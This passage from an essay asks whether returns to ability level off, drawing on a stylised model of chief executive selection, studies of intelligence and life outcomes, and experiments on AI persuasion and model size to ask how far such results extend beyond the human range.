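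So chief executives are able but rarely exceptional. Diminishing returns to ability would explain this, but so would steady returns if other things matter too. In a made-up example, a person's success score is 0.42 times their ability plus 0.91 times everything else, including luck, with each measured in standard deviations. If the one person in 10,000 with the highest score becomes a chief executive, chief executives will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in ability, close to the top 5%, even though every extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the score.

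| Ability | Chance of becoming a chief executive |
|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 48,000 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1 in 7,200 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 1 in 1,300 |
| 3 standard deviations above | 1 in 300 |

In this example, someone three standard deviations above average in ability is about 160 times as likely as an average person to become a chief executive. Most chief executives are still less able than that, because only about one person in 740 is that far above average. We therefore can't infer from chief executives' typical ability whether returns diminish.

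Better evidence comes from how outcomes change with ability. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose almost in a straight line with the traits, with no sign of levelling off. However, the traits were only weakly correlated with pay, company size and the policies executives pursued. Selection may partly explain why these correlations are weak. Someone of modest ability who becomes a chief executive probably has other strengths, such as drive or good connections. Comparing only chief executives will therefore understate how much ability helps.

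In studies of broader groups, the effect of higher intelligence depends on the outcome measured. Antonakis et al. (2017) reported that managers' leadership ratings from colleagues rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. But these ratings measure how managers appear to others, and people may find it hard to follow someone who thinks very differently from them. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four long-running studies of nearly 50,000 people in the United States and Britain. For most outcomes in work, education, health and social life, higher ability either kept helping at about the same rate or made little difference, and they found no threshold above which it stopped being useful.

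### Reading beyond the human range

Even a reliable result about people would be weak evidence about a reasoner far outside the human range. Standard deviations show how a person ranks among other people, and someone three standard deviations above average doesn't have three times the capacity. As one commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued, human planning ability may cover such a small part of the possible range that luck and other factors hide the effect of differences between people.

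In the experiment with political messages, larger models did much better than the smallest ones, but a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus. Someone who compared only models with between 7 billion and 300 billion parameters might therefore have wrongly concluded that size hardly matters. Returns did shrink at the top of the range, though, so testing a wider range doesn't always reveal further gains.

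Barak and Edelman accept that a jump in ability far beyond the human range is possible, but they see no reason to expect one. They point out that once a computer can run any program, making its parts more complicated doesn't let it compute anything fundamentally new. This is true of what a reasoner could eventually work out, but speed matters too. The debaters could have looked up and written every claim the AI made if the listener had been willing to wait for hours.

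The AI reached nearly 14 points by writing faster than any person can. A study of human persuaders alone would have suggested a ceiling of about ten, because world champions barely improved with coaching. Speed may help less in leadership, because a company can already give its chief executive a staff of analysts, and many decisions take years to show results however quickly someone makes them.
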